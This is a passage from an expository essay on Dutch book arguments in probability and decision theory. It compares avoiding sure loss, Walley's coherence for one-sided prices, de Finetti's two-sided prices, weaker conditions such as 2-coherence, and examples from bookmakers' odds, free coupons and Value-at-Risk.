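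An agent whose buying price for a bet exceeds its selling price, by contrast, can be made to lose for sure. Suppose an agent will buy a bet on event a for anything below 0.60 and sell it for anything above 0.50. An opponent can buy the bet for 0.51 and sell it back for 0.59, gaining 0.08 whether or not a occurs. No probability is compatible with these prices, because the probability of a would have to be at least 0.60 and at most 0.50. Similarly, an agent that will pay anything below 1.10 for a guaranteed payoff of 1 can lose almost 0.10 on every purchase.

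### Arbitrage as the standard of rationality

Economists call trades that bring a profit without risk "arbitrage", so a Dutch book is arbitrage against an agent. Nau and McCardle treat the absence of arbitrage as the core of economic rationality. They argue that this requirement is what remains once economists give up assumptions about human reasoning that nobody can verify or that experiments contradict, mainly the assumption that people can rank every pair of options. An agent that quotes separate buying and selling prices, and is undecided at prices in between, can still meet their standard.

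The standard of avoiding sure loss applies to markets as well as to individuals. In a securities market without arbitrage, some probability distribution places every security's expected value, discounted at the riskless interest rate, between its buying and selling prices. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, extend the idea to games by imagining an observer who bets against all the players. A player who chooses one strategy over another in effect accepts a gamble that exchanges the payoffs of the rejected strategy for those of the chosen one. The outcomes that give the observer no arbitrage against the group are exactly those that can occur in a correlated equilibrium, where players may receive coordinated recommendations and none expects to gain by departing from their own. Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, builds a general account of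 rational choice on the same principle, covering individuals, small groups of competitors and markets.

However, the threat of loss supports only part of this theory. The 1990 paper's four axioms for accepted gambles are the ones listed earlier for coherent sets of gambles, except the closure axiom. Only the axiom against sure losses forbids a loss. The agent in the table above satisfies that axiom but violates the other three.

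The axiom about sums says that an agent who would accept each of several bets singly will also accept them together. Every Dutch book needs this assumption. Nau and McCardle justify it by supposing that the bets are so small that buying one does not affect the agent's attitude to the next. Even the conclusion that a rational agent avoids sure loss therefore depends on this assumption as well as on a dislike of losing.

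Wheeler also writes that a rational agent with separate buying and selling prices must avoid sure loss but may forgo a sure gain. Later, he adopts an axiom under which the agent should accept any gamble that cannot lose. He states this as a further rule of rationality and does not derive it from the danger of a Dutch book.

The first theorem also does not show that a compatible probability represents the agent's beliefs. Nau and McCardle measure bets in money, whose value to the agent may depend on what happens. Suppose a farmer thinks a drought is as likely as not, but an extra pound would be worth twice as much to her in a drought. She will pay up to about 2/3 of a pound for a small bet that pays one pound if there is a drought, so the probability that fits her trades is 2/3, although her degree of belief is 1/2. In general, the probability of each outcome that fits such an agent's trades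 is proportional to the agent's degree of belief in that outcome multiplied by the value of an extra unit of money if it occurs. Payoffs in units of utility avoid this problem, but an observer who sees only money changing hands cannot separate the agent's beliefs from the value it places on money in each outcome.

Nau and McCardle also expect markets to make people behave more rationally, because arbitrageurs exploit those who do not, and they conclude that "Bayesians are made, not born". But arbitrage alone removes only sure losses. A trader whose buying prices are too low, or whose selling prices are too high, loses business but offers arbitrageurs no sure profit.

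### Bookmakers' odds and free coupons

Fixed-odds bookmakers are a real example of agents with one-sided prices, because they sell bets without offering to buy them at the same price. At odds of a/b, a customer who stakes b pounds receives a + b pounds if the bet wins. This is equivalent to charging b/(a + b) pounds for a bet that pays £1, so odds of 3/1 correspond to a selling price of £0.25.

If exactly one of several teams will win, a bookmaker who quotes odds on all of them avoids sure loss exactly when the selling prices add up to at least 1. If they do, dividing each price by the total gives a compatible probability. In an example from an NC State University lecture (2022), someone who sells $1 bets on each of four outcomes for $0.20 each takes in $0.80 and always pays out $1, so they lose $0.20 whatever happens.

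Nakharutai, Caiado and Troffaes (2019), in *Evaluating Betting Odds and Free Coupons Using Desirability*, checked the odds that 27 bookmakers were offering on 13 June 2016 for each of the 24 teams to win the European football championship. A customer looking for a sure gain would choose the best odds on each team, whichever bookmaker offered them. Even at those odds, buying a £1 payout on every team would have cost £1.0349 in total, so the odds avoided sure loss.

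The bookmakers' odds on France ranged from 11/4 to 10/3, so the price of a £1 payout ranged from about £0.267 down to £0.231. If we treat the 27 bookmakers as a single seller, the higher prices are too high given the lowest one, just as Jack's selling price was too high given his other prices. Customers could avoid the higher prices but not profit from them. If each bookmaker also had to buy at its own price, a customer could have bought the bet for £0.231 and sold it for £0.267, making a certain profit of nearly 4 pence per £1 payout.

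The researchers then added a free coupon, using simplified rules. A new customer's first bet with a bookmaker earned a free stake of the same size, which had to be bet on a different team with that bookmaker. For the bookmaker they examined, 4 of the 552 ways to choose a team for the first bet and another for the coupon allowed a sure gain.

| First bet | Coupon | Sure gain per £1 of first bet |
|---|---|---|
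| France | Germany | £0.2093 |
| France | Spain | £0.0950 |
| Germany | Spain | £0.0950 |
| Germany | France | £0.0117 |

In the most profitable plan, a customer would stake £1 on France at this bookmaker's odds of 3/1 and use the £1 coupon on Germany at 4/1. The bet on France would return £4 if France won, including the stake. The coupon would also return £4 if Germany won, because a coupon pays the winnings but not the stake. A £4 payout on each of the other 22 teams would cost about £2.79 in total. The whole plan would cost about £3.79 and return £4 whichever team won.

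The coupon added one more transaction to those the bookmaker already accepted, without changing any of the odds, and no probability was compatible with the new combination. This need not have been a mistake, since bookmakers offer coupons to attract new customers. If a new customer is worth more than 21 pence to the bookmaker, the bookmaker does not lose money overall.

### The agent that refuses every bet

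If the argument requires only avoiding sure loss, an agent can satisfy it by never betting. It can set a buying price of 0 and a selling price of 1 for a bet on any uncertain event, and these prices are compatible with every probability. *An Ambiguous State Machine* (2025) calls a machine of this kind a "dutch book refuser", since it can turn down any finite odds without exposing itself to a sure loss. Critics can object that we learn little about rational belief from a test this easy to pass.

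One reply is that the test detects conflicts between an agent's commitments, and an agent with no commitments has no conflicts. Logical consistency works the same way, since a person with no beliefs cannot contradict themselves. Requiring coherence does not remove the problem either because, as Wheeler explains, an agent that accepts only gambles that cannot lose is still coherent.

When refusing to bet is unreasonable, the fault usually lies in how the agent treats its evidence. Miranda distinguishes internal rationality, whether a person's judgements fit together, from external rationality, whether they fit the evidence. Suppose an agent knows that 30 of the 100 marbles in an urn are red and that someone will draw one at random. If it still won't pay anything for a bet on red, it is ignoring what it knows. Under a rule that prices should match known chances, this is a mistake, but a Dutch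 book argument cannot show that it is. Miranda notes that Walley himself thought even coherence might be too weak to capture rational reasoning fully, and that one could add further principles.

Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, considers a harder version of the objection. The other 70 marbles in the urn are yellow or blue, in unknown proportions. A very cautious agent will pay 0.30 for a bet on red but nothing for a bet on yellow or on blue, since there may be no marbles of that colour. Someone offers the agent all three bets, at 0.30 for red and 0.10 each for yellow and blue. Together they cost 0.50 and are certain to pay 1. If the agent judges each bet separately, it will refuse the bets on yellow and blue and miss a certain gain of 0.50.

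Bradley replies that the agent can still accept the three bets as a package, because it should prefer bets that are certain to pay more. This rule is sensible, but the threat of a Dutch book does not establish it, since an agent that breaks the rule by refusing all three bets has exactly as much money as before. Nau summarizes the standard for handling money as "don't throw it away or allow your pocket to be picked". An agent that accepts a Dutch book allows its pocket to be picked, whereas refusing a free 0.50 is closer to throwing money away. An exploitation argument can forbid that refusal only if a missed gain counts as a loss.

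## The view that prices must follow from one another

Walley argues for coherence by working out what else an agent has agreed to by accepting certain transactions. If that includes buying something for more than the agent's own stated maximum buying price, the agent has contradicted itself. This argument does not depend on anyone exploiting the agent or even offering it a bet.

### The argument from commitments

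Miranda sets out the premises:

- The agent does not accept a transaction that loses in every outcome.
- If the agent accepts a transaction, it also accepts any other that gives it more in every outcome.
- If the agent accepts several transactions, it also accepts any positive combination of them.

The argument against accepting a sure loss requires only the premises about losses and combinations, while the argument for coherence also requires the premise about better deals. The agent in the running example accepts the bets on a and b at 0.29 each, so it accepts the pair for 0.58. Buying "a or b" for 0.55 is a better deal in every outcome, so the agent should accept it too, although its stated limit is 0.50.

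This argument doesn't involve an opponent or use the premise about losses. The agent's willingness to buy the two bets conflicts with its unwillingness to buy a single equivalent bet. The argument can therefore count against an agent whose only fault is a price that is too low. For the same reason, the idea that a rational agent avoids losing money doesn't support the argument.

In *Williams Coherence and Beyond*, Pelessoni and Vicig (2009) read the coherence formula as a betting scheme in which the agent may have to sell one gamble at its buying price. But an agent with a separate selling price has never agreed to such a sale, and Walley's argument does not depend on one.

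The premise about better deals is hard to reject if the agent cares only about payoffs and its prices reflect what it thinks the bets are worth. The argument sets aside two complications. A buyer may refuse to pay 0.55 today because they hope to haggle the price down to 0.45 tomorrow, and that refusal reveals little about the buyer's beliefs. A generous offer can also be a sign that the bet is worth less than the agent thought, if the person making the offer knows more than the agent does.

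### Bets that are acceptable singly

Philosophers call the premise about combinations the package principle. The usual objection is that the value of a bet can depend on which other bets the agent holds. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, traces this objection to Henry Kyburg in 1978 and to a 1986 article by Frederic Schick. If the objection is right, an agent may value a bet on *a* at 0.30 and a bet on *b* at 0.30 without valuing the pair at 0.60.

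Schwarz (2018), in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, describes an agent who has already placed a large bet that she will buy no more bets today. She may refuse any further bet, however cheap, because buying it would lose her the large one. He also points out that a Dutch book against prices that do not add up takes at least three transactions. If the agent cares about the net result of all her transactions rather than each one in isolation, it is unclear why she should make all three.

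After buying the bet on a, the agent in the running example could defend itself by comparing that bet alone for 0.30 with "a or b" for 0.60, and declining the bet on b. It would then never pay 0.60 for "a or b", whether as one bet or two, so its actions would be consistent with its limit of 0.50.

Defenders of the package principle can reply that this agent needs a reason to decline. If the bets do not affect each other and utility is linear, the bet on b is worth the same whatever the agent already holds. And if the agent's offer for b lapses once it has bought a, then 0.30 was its price for b only on the unstated condition that it had not already bought a.

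Walley also assumes less than de Finetti, whose single prices make a pair of bets worth exactly the sum of its parts. Walley requires only that the pair be worth at least that much. In the urn with 30 red marbles and 70 that are yellow or blue in unknown proportions, a cautious agent may pay nothing for a bet on yellow and nothing for a bet on blue, but 0.70 for the two together. Schick's objection therefore counts against Walley's theory only when a package is worth less than its parts.

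Value-at-Risk, a widely used method in finance, can value a package at less than the sum of its parts. It ignores the worst results up to a chosen probability and values a position by the worst result that remains. *2-coherent and 2-convex Conditional Lower Previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2016) analyses it as a way of setting prices. Suppose a bank ignores the worst 5% and is considering 25 loans, exactly one of which will default, with each equally likely to be the one. A loan earns 1 if the borrower repays and loses 20 otherwise. Each loan has a 4% chance of default, so the method ignores that risk and values the loan at 1. The separate values add up to 25, but the method values the 25 loans together at 4, because they are certain to earn 24 − 20 = 4.

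A bank that paid the separate values would lose 21 for certain. It could avoid the loss by valuing the whole package before buying, as critics of the package principle suggest. But the separate values would still be wrong, because each leaves out a risk that the loan carries. In this case the failure of the package principle is a sign of a bad valuation method.

Armendt offers a different defence of Dutch book arguments. He follows Ramsey, who thought it absurd for a person's choices to depend on how the options are presented. Armendt argues that the opponent and the loss only illustrate a fault the agent already has, which is evaluating the same option in two ways at once. He calls this "divided-mind inconsistency" and treats it as a flaw even if it leads to no loss. He allows that the flaw may be minor, and that a large enough reward could make it worth having.

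Armendt was defending probabilistic coherence and set vague beliefs aside, but his diagnosis fits Walley's argument well. An agent can value "a or b" at 0.60 under one description and 0.50 under another without giving any opponent a way to profit. The argument still needs the package principle, because an agent that would buy either bet but not both has not valued the pair at 0.60, and so has not given the same thing two different values.

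A Dutch book made of several bets also needs the package principle, so one cannot keep the ban on sure loss while giving up coherence just by rejecting that principle. The premise about better deals and the meaning of a stated price separate the two conditions.

### Unfinished prices and firm refusals

An agent may have stated a price of 0.50 for "a or b" only because it has not worked out whether to pay more. On this reading, its stated prices only have to avoid sure loss, and the natural extension can complete them into coherent prices. The agent is not irrational merely because it has not yet done that calculation.

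The price means something different if the agent has considered paying 0.55 and refused. A single number cannot distinguish the two cases. Similarly, Walley noted that a buying price of zero for exchanging gamble Y for gamble X shows that the agent considers X at least as good as Y, but not whether it considers X strictly better.

In the framework that Coussement and colleagues use, an agent may accept a gamble, reject it or leave it unresolved. It finds a gamble desirable if it accepts the gamble and rejects giving it away. It is indifferent if it would accept either the gamble or its negative, so an agent can accept a gamble without finding it desirable. Under an axiom called "sweetened deals", adding a desirable gamble to an accepted one always produces a desirable gamble.

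Inference in this framework starts from a list of accepted gambles and a list of rejected ones and adds only what they imply. It fails if the accepted gambles, together with those that everyone should accept, combine into one that the agent rejects. In the running example, the bets on a and b imply the purchase of "a or b" at 0.55. If the agent has left that purchase unresolved, the inference adds it to the accepted list. If the agent has rejected it, the lists conflict, although no one can profit from the conflict.

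Coussement and colleagues focus on agents that reject a bet only if they want to take the other side. If such an agent rejects buying "a or b" at 0.55, it is willing to sell it at 0.55. An opponent can then sell it the bets on a and b for almost 0.60, buy "a or b" from it for 0.55, and keep nearly 0.05 whatever happens. So such an agent either has not yet decided whether to buy "a or b" at prices between 0.50 and 0.60, or it rejects some of those prices and is exposed to a sure loss.

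The dispute is about an agent that firmly refuses to buy at 0.55 but does not want to sell at that price either. Walley's argument implies that this agent is inconsistent, but the agent does not need to change its price to avoid a Dutch book.

### Weaker conditions

One can weaken Walley's argument by giving up some of its premises. Pelessoni and Vicig have worked out what remains when one restricts either the number of gambles in the coherence formula or the stakes on them.

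Under 2-coherence, the formula combines at most two gambles at a time. This amounts to giving up the package principle, so two accepted gambles need not have an acceptable sum, as long as the sum is not certain to lose. The prices in the running example are 2-coherent, because detecting their fault requires comparing three bets: a, b and "a or b".

But 2-coherence does not even guarantee that the agent avoids sure loss. *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions* gives a family of examples. In one of them, exactly one of a, b and c will occur, and the agent will pay 0.35 for a bet on each that returns 1 if it wins. Any two bets cost 0.70, so the agent gains if either wins. All three together cost 1.05 and return exactly 1, so an agent who buys them all loses 0.05 whatever happens.

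Convexity instead allows any number of purchases but requires their stakes to add up to the stake on the subtracted gamble. The price of a bet can therefore rise less than proportionally with its payoff. For example, an agent may pay 0.30 for a bet that pays 1 if event a occurs but only 0.50 for one that pays 2. These prices satisfy convexity, but coherence would require at least 0.60 for the larger bet. Pelessoni and Vicig suggest that a trader might set such prices because they may be unable to exchange a large holding at the usual price per unit.

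Convexity works best with a further rule, called centring, that a gamble paying nothing has a price of zero. Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig (2017), in *Weak Dutch Books with Imprecise Previsions*, note that without this rule a price may lie outside the range of the gamble's payoffs. Centred convex prices always avoid sure loss. Each probability in a set carries a fixed surcharge, the smallest of which is zero, and a gamble's price is the lowest total of expected payoff and surcharge across the set. In the example above, *a* has a chance of 0.30 under one probability, which has no surcharge, and 0.20 under another, which has a surcharge of 0.10. The total for the smaller bet is then 0.30 under both, and the total for the larger bet is 0.60 under the first and 0.50 under the second.

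The weakest of these conditions, 2-convexity, compares only two gambles at equal stakes. Value-at-Risk always satisfies centred 2-convexity but can fail 2-coherence. In Pelessoni and Vicig's example, a gamble is equally likely to lose 1 or win 2, and Value-at-Risk is set to exclude the worst 60% of results. This gives a buying price of 2 and a selling price of −1, so the agent would buy the gamble for almost 2 and then pay almost 1 to get rid of it.

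The table compares the conditions for an agent that prices every gamble.

| Condition | A gamble that never pays less never costs less | Doubling the payoffs doubles the price | A sum costs at least as much as its parts | No sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Centred convexity | Yes | Not always | Not always | Yes |
| 2-coherence | Yes | Yes | Not always | Not always |
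| Centred 2-convexity | Yes | Not always | Not always | Not always |
| Avoiding sure loss | Not always | Not always | Not always | Yes |

For such an agent, coherence is equivalent to convexity and 2-coherence together. Convexity requires the price of an equal mixture of two gambles to be at least the average of their prices. Under 2-coherence, doubling the mixture doubles its price, so the price of the two gambles together must be at least the sum of their separate prices.

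Prices that satisfy the weaker conditions of 2-coherence or centred 2-convexity still lie between a gamble's lowest and highest payoffs. Each condition also has its own version of the natural extension, so an agent can always price new gambles without violating the condition. The rule that links prices before and after new evidence also holds, although it may no longer determine a single new price.

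However, the inferences can be very weak. From prices of 0.30 for a and 0.30 for b, the 2-coherent extension supports only 0.30 for "a or b", where coherence supports 0.60. The 2-convex extension can be much weaker. *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions* proves that this extension, when it starts from prices for events alone, never supports a price more than 1 above a gamble's lowest payoff. From a price of 0.30 for a bet on a, it supports only 0.30 for a gamble that pays 1,000 if a occurs, where coherence supports 300. Pelessoni and Vicig do not recommend the weaker conditions as general replacements for coherence, but value them partly because they cover methods, such as Value-at-Risk, that coherence excludes.

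Pelessoni and Vicig show that comparing three gambles at a time is an unstable compromise, using an example from Walley with four outcomes, a, b, c and d. The agent will pay 0.50 for a bet on any two or three outcomes that include a, 1 for a guaranteed 1, and nothing for a bet on any other event. These prices pass every comparison of up to three gambles. Yet the bets on "a or b", "a or c" and "a or d" together cost 1.50 and pay 3 if a occurs and 1 otherwise. This is the same payoff as a guaranteed 1 plus two bets on a, so the agent in effect pays 0.50 for two bets on a, although its stated price for one is zero.

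The agent cannot go on to price every gamble and still pass the three-gamble test. Once every package has its own price, the test is equivalent to coherence, because comparing a package with two parts at a time is enough to detect any incoherence.

Williams's version of coherence weakens a different part of Walley's theory. It covers bets that lapse, with the price refunded, unless some condition holds. The test excludes outcomes in which every bet lapses, because the zero result in those outcomes could hide a loss in all the others. For bets without conditions, the version Pelessoni and Vicig use is the same as Walley's coherence.

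Williams's version of coherence for conditional bets does not require conglomerability, which is roughly the rule that a gamble is acceptable outright if it is acceptable given each of a set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities, even when there are infinitely many of them. Williams's version always has a natural extension, which Walley's conditional version sometimes lacks.

### What coherence leaves open

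Walley concedes that coherence may be too weak, which leaves room for further principles. Miranda mentions symmetry and independence among them. For example, an agent who has no evidence distinguishing two outcomes might have to give them equal prices. Such rules depend on the agent's evidence, so they do not follow from the argument about commitments.

One could also try to strengthen coherence without considering evidence. Corsato and colleagues study weak Dutch books, combinations whose best possible result is exactly zero. Coherence permits them. For example, an agent may have a buying price of 1 for a bet on an event that might not occur, although at that price it can lose but never gain. Strict consistency rules them out, and Corsato and colleagues prove that coherent prices satisfy it exactly when every possible event has a positive lower probability. The cautious agent with the urn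 violates strict consistency because it will pay nothing for a bet on yellow or on blue. To satisfy it, the agent would have to offer a positive price for each bet, although it knows that the urn may contain no marbles of that colour.

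## The view that rational prices are single probabilities

De Finetti reached a stronger conclusion than Walley. He held that a rational agent has one price for each gamble, and that all its prices must fit a single probability function. His argument is also simpler, because it relies only on the threat of a certain loss and not on what else the agent's commitments imply. He could reach the stronger conclusion this way because he did not allow his agent to refuse a trade.

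### De Finetti's theorem

The agent names a price for each gamble and must then buy or sell any amount at that price, as the opponent chooses. If it prices the gambles X₁, …, Xₙ at μ₁, …, μₙ, its total gain is

c₁(X₁ − μ₁) + c₂(X₂ − μ₂) + … + cₙ(Xₙ − μₙ).

As Wheeler explains, the opponent picks the size and sign of each c. The agent must buy c units if c is positive and sell |c| units if it is negative. In the test for one-sided prices, the corresponding λs could not be negative.

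De Finetti proved that the opponent can guarantee a profit exactly when the prices do not extend to a probability function. Maggis (2023) reconstructs the proof for bets on events in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions*. Probabilities are never negative, equal 1 for a certain event, and add up for events that exclude each other. An agent whose prices break any of these rules can be made to lose, as the following cases show.

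| Prices | What the opponent does | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 for a bet on a | Buys it, so the agent pays 0.10 to part with it | At least 0.10 |
| 0.90 for a certain 1 | Buys it | 0.10 |
| 0.30 for a, 0.30 for b, 0.50 for "a or b" | Sells the bets on a and b, buys "a or b" | 0.10 |
| 0.30 for a, 0.30 for b, 0.70 for "a or b" | Buys the bets on a and b, sells "a or b" | 0.10 |

An agent that quoted only buying prices could use the prices in either of the last two rows without risking a sure loss. If the price for "a or b" were 0.70, those buying prices would also be coherent.

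Conversely, suppose the prices are expected payoffs under one probability function. Each term in the agent's total then has expected value zero, whatever the sign of its c. The total therefore has expected value zero too, so it cannot be a sure loss, by the same reasoning as for one-sided prices with a compatible probability. The same proof covers gambles with any bounded payoffs.

With infinitely many outcomes, an agent can pass de Finetti's test and still lose something whatever happens. Maggis considers a gamble that pays some number above 0 and up to 1. An agent that prices it at 0 must give it away on demand, but the loss can be arbitrarily small, so it does not count as a sure loss. The probability function that fits this price is only finitely additive, so the probabilities of an infinite sequence of disjoint events need not sum to the probability of their union.

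### How two-sided prices close the gap

An agent that states only buying prices can avoid sure loss even if one of its prices is too low. De Finetti's agent must also sell each gamble at its stated price, so a price that is too low exposes it to sure loss. Whenever the coherence formula gives a negative result, an opponent can therefore make the agent lose that amount.

We can also show this using compatible probabilities. Since selling a gamble is the same as buying its negative, we can add the negative of every gamble to the agent's list, with P(−f) = −P(f). Suppose the prices on this longer list avoid sure loss. Then at least one compatible probability exists. Let E[f] be the expected payoff of f under one such probability.

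1. Because the probability is compatible with the price of f, E[f] ≥ P(f).
2. Because it is compatible with the price of −f, E[−f] ≥ P(−f). This is the same as −E[f] ≥ −P(f), so E[f] ≤ P(f).
3. Therefore E[f] = P(f).

Under every compatible probability, each gamble's expected payoff equals its stated price, so that price is also the minimum expected payoff, as coherence requires. Miranda calls such a set of prices a linear prevision. Several probability functions may fit the prices if the agent has priced only a few gambles, but only one fits if it has priced every event.

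The argument depends on the buying and selling prices being equal. Wheeler's agent buys a bet at 0.30 and sells it at 0.70, which amounts to buying the negative of the bet at −0.70. Its list includes both the bet and its negative and avoids sure loss, but step 2 now shows only that E[f] ≤ 0.70. Any probability from 0.30 to 0.70 is consistent with the agent's prices.

### Four gambles that pass both tests separately

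Miranda's four gambles, each priced at 0, show why one must test two-sided prices for buying and selling together. There are five possible outcomes.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| g₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| g₃ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| g₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g₁ + g₂ − g₃ − g₄ | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The zeros are coherent as buying prices. The four gambles have expected payoffs of 0, 0, 1 and 0 if x₁ has probability 1, and 0, 0, 0 and 1 if x₂ has probability 1. Both probability assignments are compatible with the prices, and each gamble has an expected payoff of 0 under at least one of them.

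They are also coherent as selling prices. If x₄ has probability 2/3 and x₅ has probability 1/3, the expected payoffs of the four gambles are 0, −1, 0 and 0. If those probabilities are swapped, the expected payoffs are −1, 0, 0 and 0. No gamble has an expected payoff above 0 in either case, and each has an expected payoff of exactly 0 in at least one.

But no single probability gives all four gambles an expected payoff of 0. If one did, the combination in the last row would also have an expected payoff of 0, but it always pays −1. An agent that buys g₁ and g₂ and sells g₃ and g₄ therefore loses 1 for certain. The buying test does not detect this loss because it allows only one sale. An agent that sells g₃ but not g₄, for example, breaks even when x₂ occurs.

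### Reasons for requiring a two-sided price

The theorem applies only to an agent that will buy or sell a bet at the same price. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the standard argument starts from the premise that an agent with degree of belief q in a claim should take either side of a bet on it at a price of q per unit. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* (1993) calls it a very strong assumption that every claim has one such fair value.

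De Finetti's own reason for requiring a single price was to measure belief. In 1931 he conceded that the terms on which someone accepts one bet may reflect a love or fear of risk more than a belief. He therefore imagined a bookmaker who must take bets in either direction on the same terms. If his price is too high, customers will sell to him, and if it is too low, they will buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* reports a related point from the philosopher Jon Williamson. A person may refuse every bet except at extremely favourable odds, which reveals little about what they believe, whereas a single price reveals something. The same article reports Mark Kaplan's objection that someone who says 0.8 only because they have to name a number may have no reason for choosing 0.8.

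I-cut-you-choose procedures of this kind discourage people from shading their prices. But they require everyone to give a single number, so they can't show that everyone had one beforehand. Bradley imagines a stricter procedure in which every price must be 0 or 1. To avoid a Dutch book, a person would have to price each event as if they knew whether it would happen, but it wouldn't follow that rational people are certain about everything.

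De Finetti and Savage accepted in 1962 that no real person would take all the bets their theory requires. Vicig and Seidenfeld report that the two thought a gap between buying and selling prices showed only that the person had not reflected enough, or that an observer did not fully know the person's opinions. De Finetti and Savage compared the situation to a triangle that has a definite area, which we can only bound because we know just its longest and shortest sides.

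This comparison assumes that a definite number exists, which is the point in dispute. Vicig and Seidenfeld test this assumption on a well-known puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. One third of the chips in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win 1,000 euros if a red chip is drawn than if a black one is, which requires a probability of black below 1/3. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which requires a probability of yellow below 1/3 and therefore a probability of black above 1/3. No single probability explains both choices, however long the person reflects. An agent that compares options by their lowest expected payoff would make both choices.

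Another defence is that people often have to choose, and that we can take them to regard what they choose as at least as good as what they reject. However, being undecided differs from being indifferent. An agent who is indifferent about buying a bet at 0.50 would buy it at 0.49, while Wheeler's agent may be undecided at both prices. An agent that cannot abstain does need a consistent threshold, because buying a bet at 0.50 and selling it at 0.40 loses 0.10. Bradley agrees that someone who had to take one side of every bet would need to follow the probability rules to avoid a Dutch book. But the threshold may be only a policy for trading safely. In his urn of 30 red marbles and 70 that are yellow or blue, prices of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35 for bets on red, yellow and blue are safe, and so are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60.

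A further argument, that declining is itself a choice and a poor one, is valid only for an agent that already has a single probability. For that agent, if one side of a bet has an expected gain of e, the other side has −e, so at least one side is no worse than staying out. If Wheeler's agent considers every probability from 0.30 to 0.70 possible, then at a price of 0.50 the expected gain from buying ranges from −0.20 to 0.20, and so does the expected gain from selling. In a more concrete case from *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), someone is about to roll one of several different dice, and the agent does not know which. It makes sense for the agent to set its buying price for a bet on a six by the die with the lowest chance of a six, and its selling price by the die with the highest.

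De Finetti and Savage tried to show that such caution is expensive. In Vicig and Seidenfeld's version of their example, an agent can buy any of 200 tickets, each with a prize of 100 euros. Half the tickets pay if event A occurs, and are priced at 1 euro, 2 euros and so on up to 100. The other half have the same prices and pay if A does not occur. An agent with a single probability of 0.63 for A buys 63 tickets on A and 37 against it. An agent with prices of 0.53 and 0.73 for A buys 53 on A and 27 against it, if it takes only the tickets that are favourable on their own. The second agent ends up 90 euros behind the first whether or not A occurs, because the 20 tickets that only the first agent buys cost 910 euros and are certain to return 1,000.

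Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that an agent with two prices should not judge each ticket on its own. It can compare whole combinations, reject any that pays less than another in every outcome, and buy the same 100 tickets. Even the agent that buys 80 tickets makes at least 891 euros. The example concerns a missed gain, as does the pair of bets that Adam Elga later used against imprecise probabilities, so it does not show that two prices lead to a sure loss.

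### Bradley's reply

Bradley isolates the two-sided premise with four rules for preferences between bets, which he takes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. An agent should prefer a set of bets that leaves it at least as well off in every outcome. Its preferences should be transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It should follow a version of the package principle. Finally, under the rule Halpern calls complementarity, it should prefer either a bet or its opposite side at any price. Together the four rules imply that the agent's prices are probabilities, and Bradley rejects only complementarity.

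He uses the very cautious agent to illustrate the problem. She will pay up to 0.30 for a bet on red and nothing for a bet on yellow or for a bet on blue. Since she won't pay 0.10 for a bet on yellow, complementarity requires her to pay 0.90 for a bet against yellow. The same goes for blue. She won't pay 0.40 for a bet on red, so she must pay 0.60 for a bet against it.

| | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
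| Against red, bought for 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Against blue, bought for 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| Against yellow, bought for 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.90 |
| All three bets | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The bet against red is a good one, since 70 of the 100 marbles are not red. The problem lies in the other two bets. Complementarity treats her refusal to bet on yellow as confidence that the marble will not be yellow. That would be right if she knew that the urn held very few yellow marbles, but she knows only that it holds between 0 and 70, so she has little reason to bet either way. If she may refuse both sides of a bet, she buys only the bet against red and there is no Dutch book.

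Bradley does not recommend such extreme caution, and the other three rules still constrain prices when complementarity is dropped. He derives from them that a buying price never exceeds the selling price for the same bet. If two events cannot both happen, the buying price of a bet that one of them will happen is at least the sum of the buying prices for the two events, and its selling price is at most the sum of their selling prices. Adding complementarity makes buying and selling prices equal, which turns the two inequalities into the addition rule for probabilities.

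### Why the threat of loss cannot supply the premise

Refusing a trade never creates a sure loss. Requiring an agent to trade both ways only adds to the trades it must accept, so the requirement can expose a previously safe agent to sure loss.

The agent in the running example loses 0.10 once it must also sell at its buying prices. It can prevent this loss by raising its price for "a or b" to 0.60 and continuing to trade in both directions, or by still paying no more than 0.50 and refusing to sell for less than 0.60. Either change stops the opponent from making a certain profit, so the danger of a Dutch book gives no reason to prefer the single price. De Finetti's theorem applies in full to a trader who has contracted to buy and sell at one price, but that trader's obligation to do so comes from the contract.

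## The view that exploitability depends on the decision rule

The arguments so far start from an agent's prices, but many philosophers want a conclusion about its credences, or numerical degrees of confidence in various claims. An opponent can take money from an agent only through trades the agent accepts, and those depend on the rule it uses to turn credences into choices. Under some sensible rules, an agent can have credences that break the laws of probability without ever accepting a Dutch book.

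### Credences and fair prices

The standard argument assumes that an agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain should pay anything below 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, calls this assumption Ramsey's Thesis. Hedden (2013), in *Incoherence without exploitability*, objects that we already have a general rule for choosing, to maximise expected utility, and that bets should not need a separate one.

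To apply the general rule, multiply each possible result by the agent's credence that it will happen, and add. If c gives the agent's credences, the expected gain from paying q for a bet on A is

c(A)(1 − q) − c(not A)q,

which is zero when q = c(A) / [c(A) + c(not A)].

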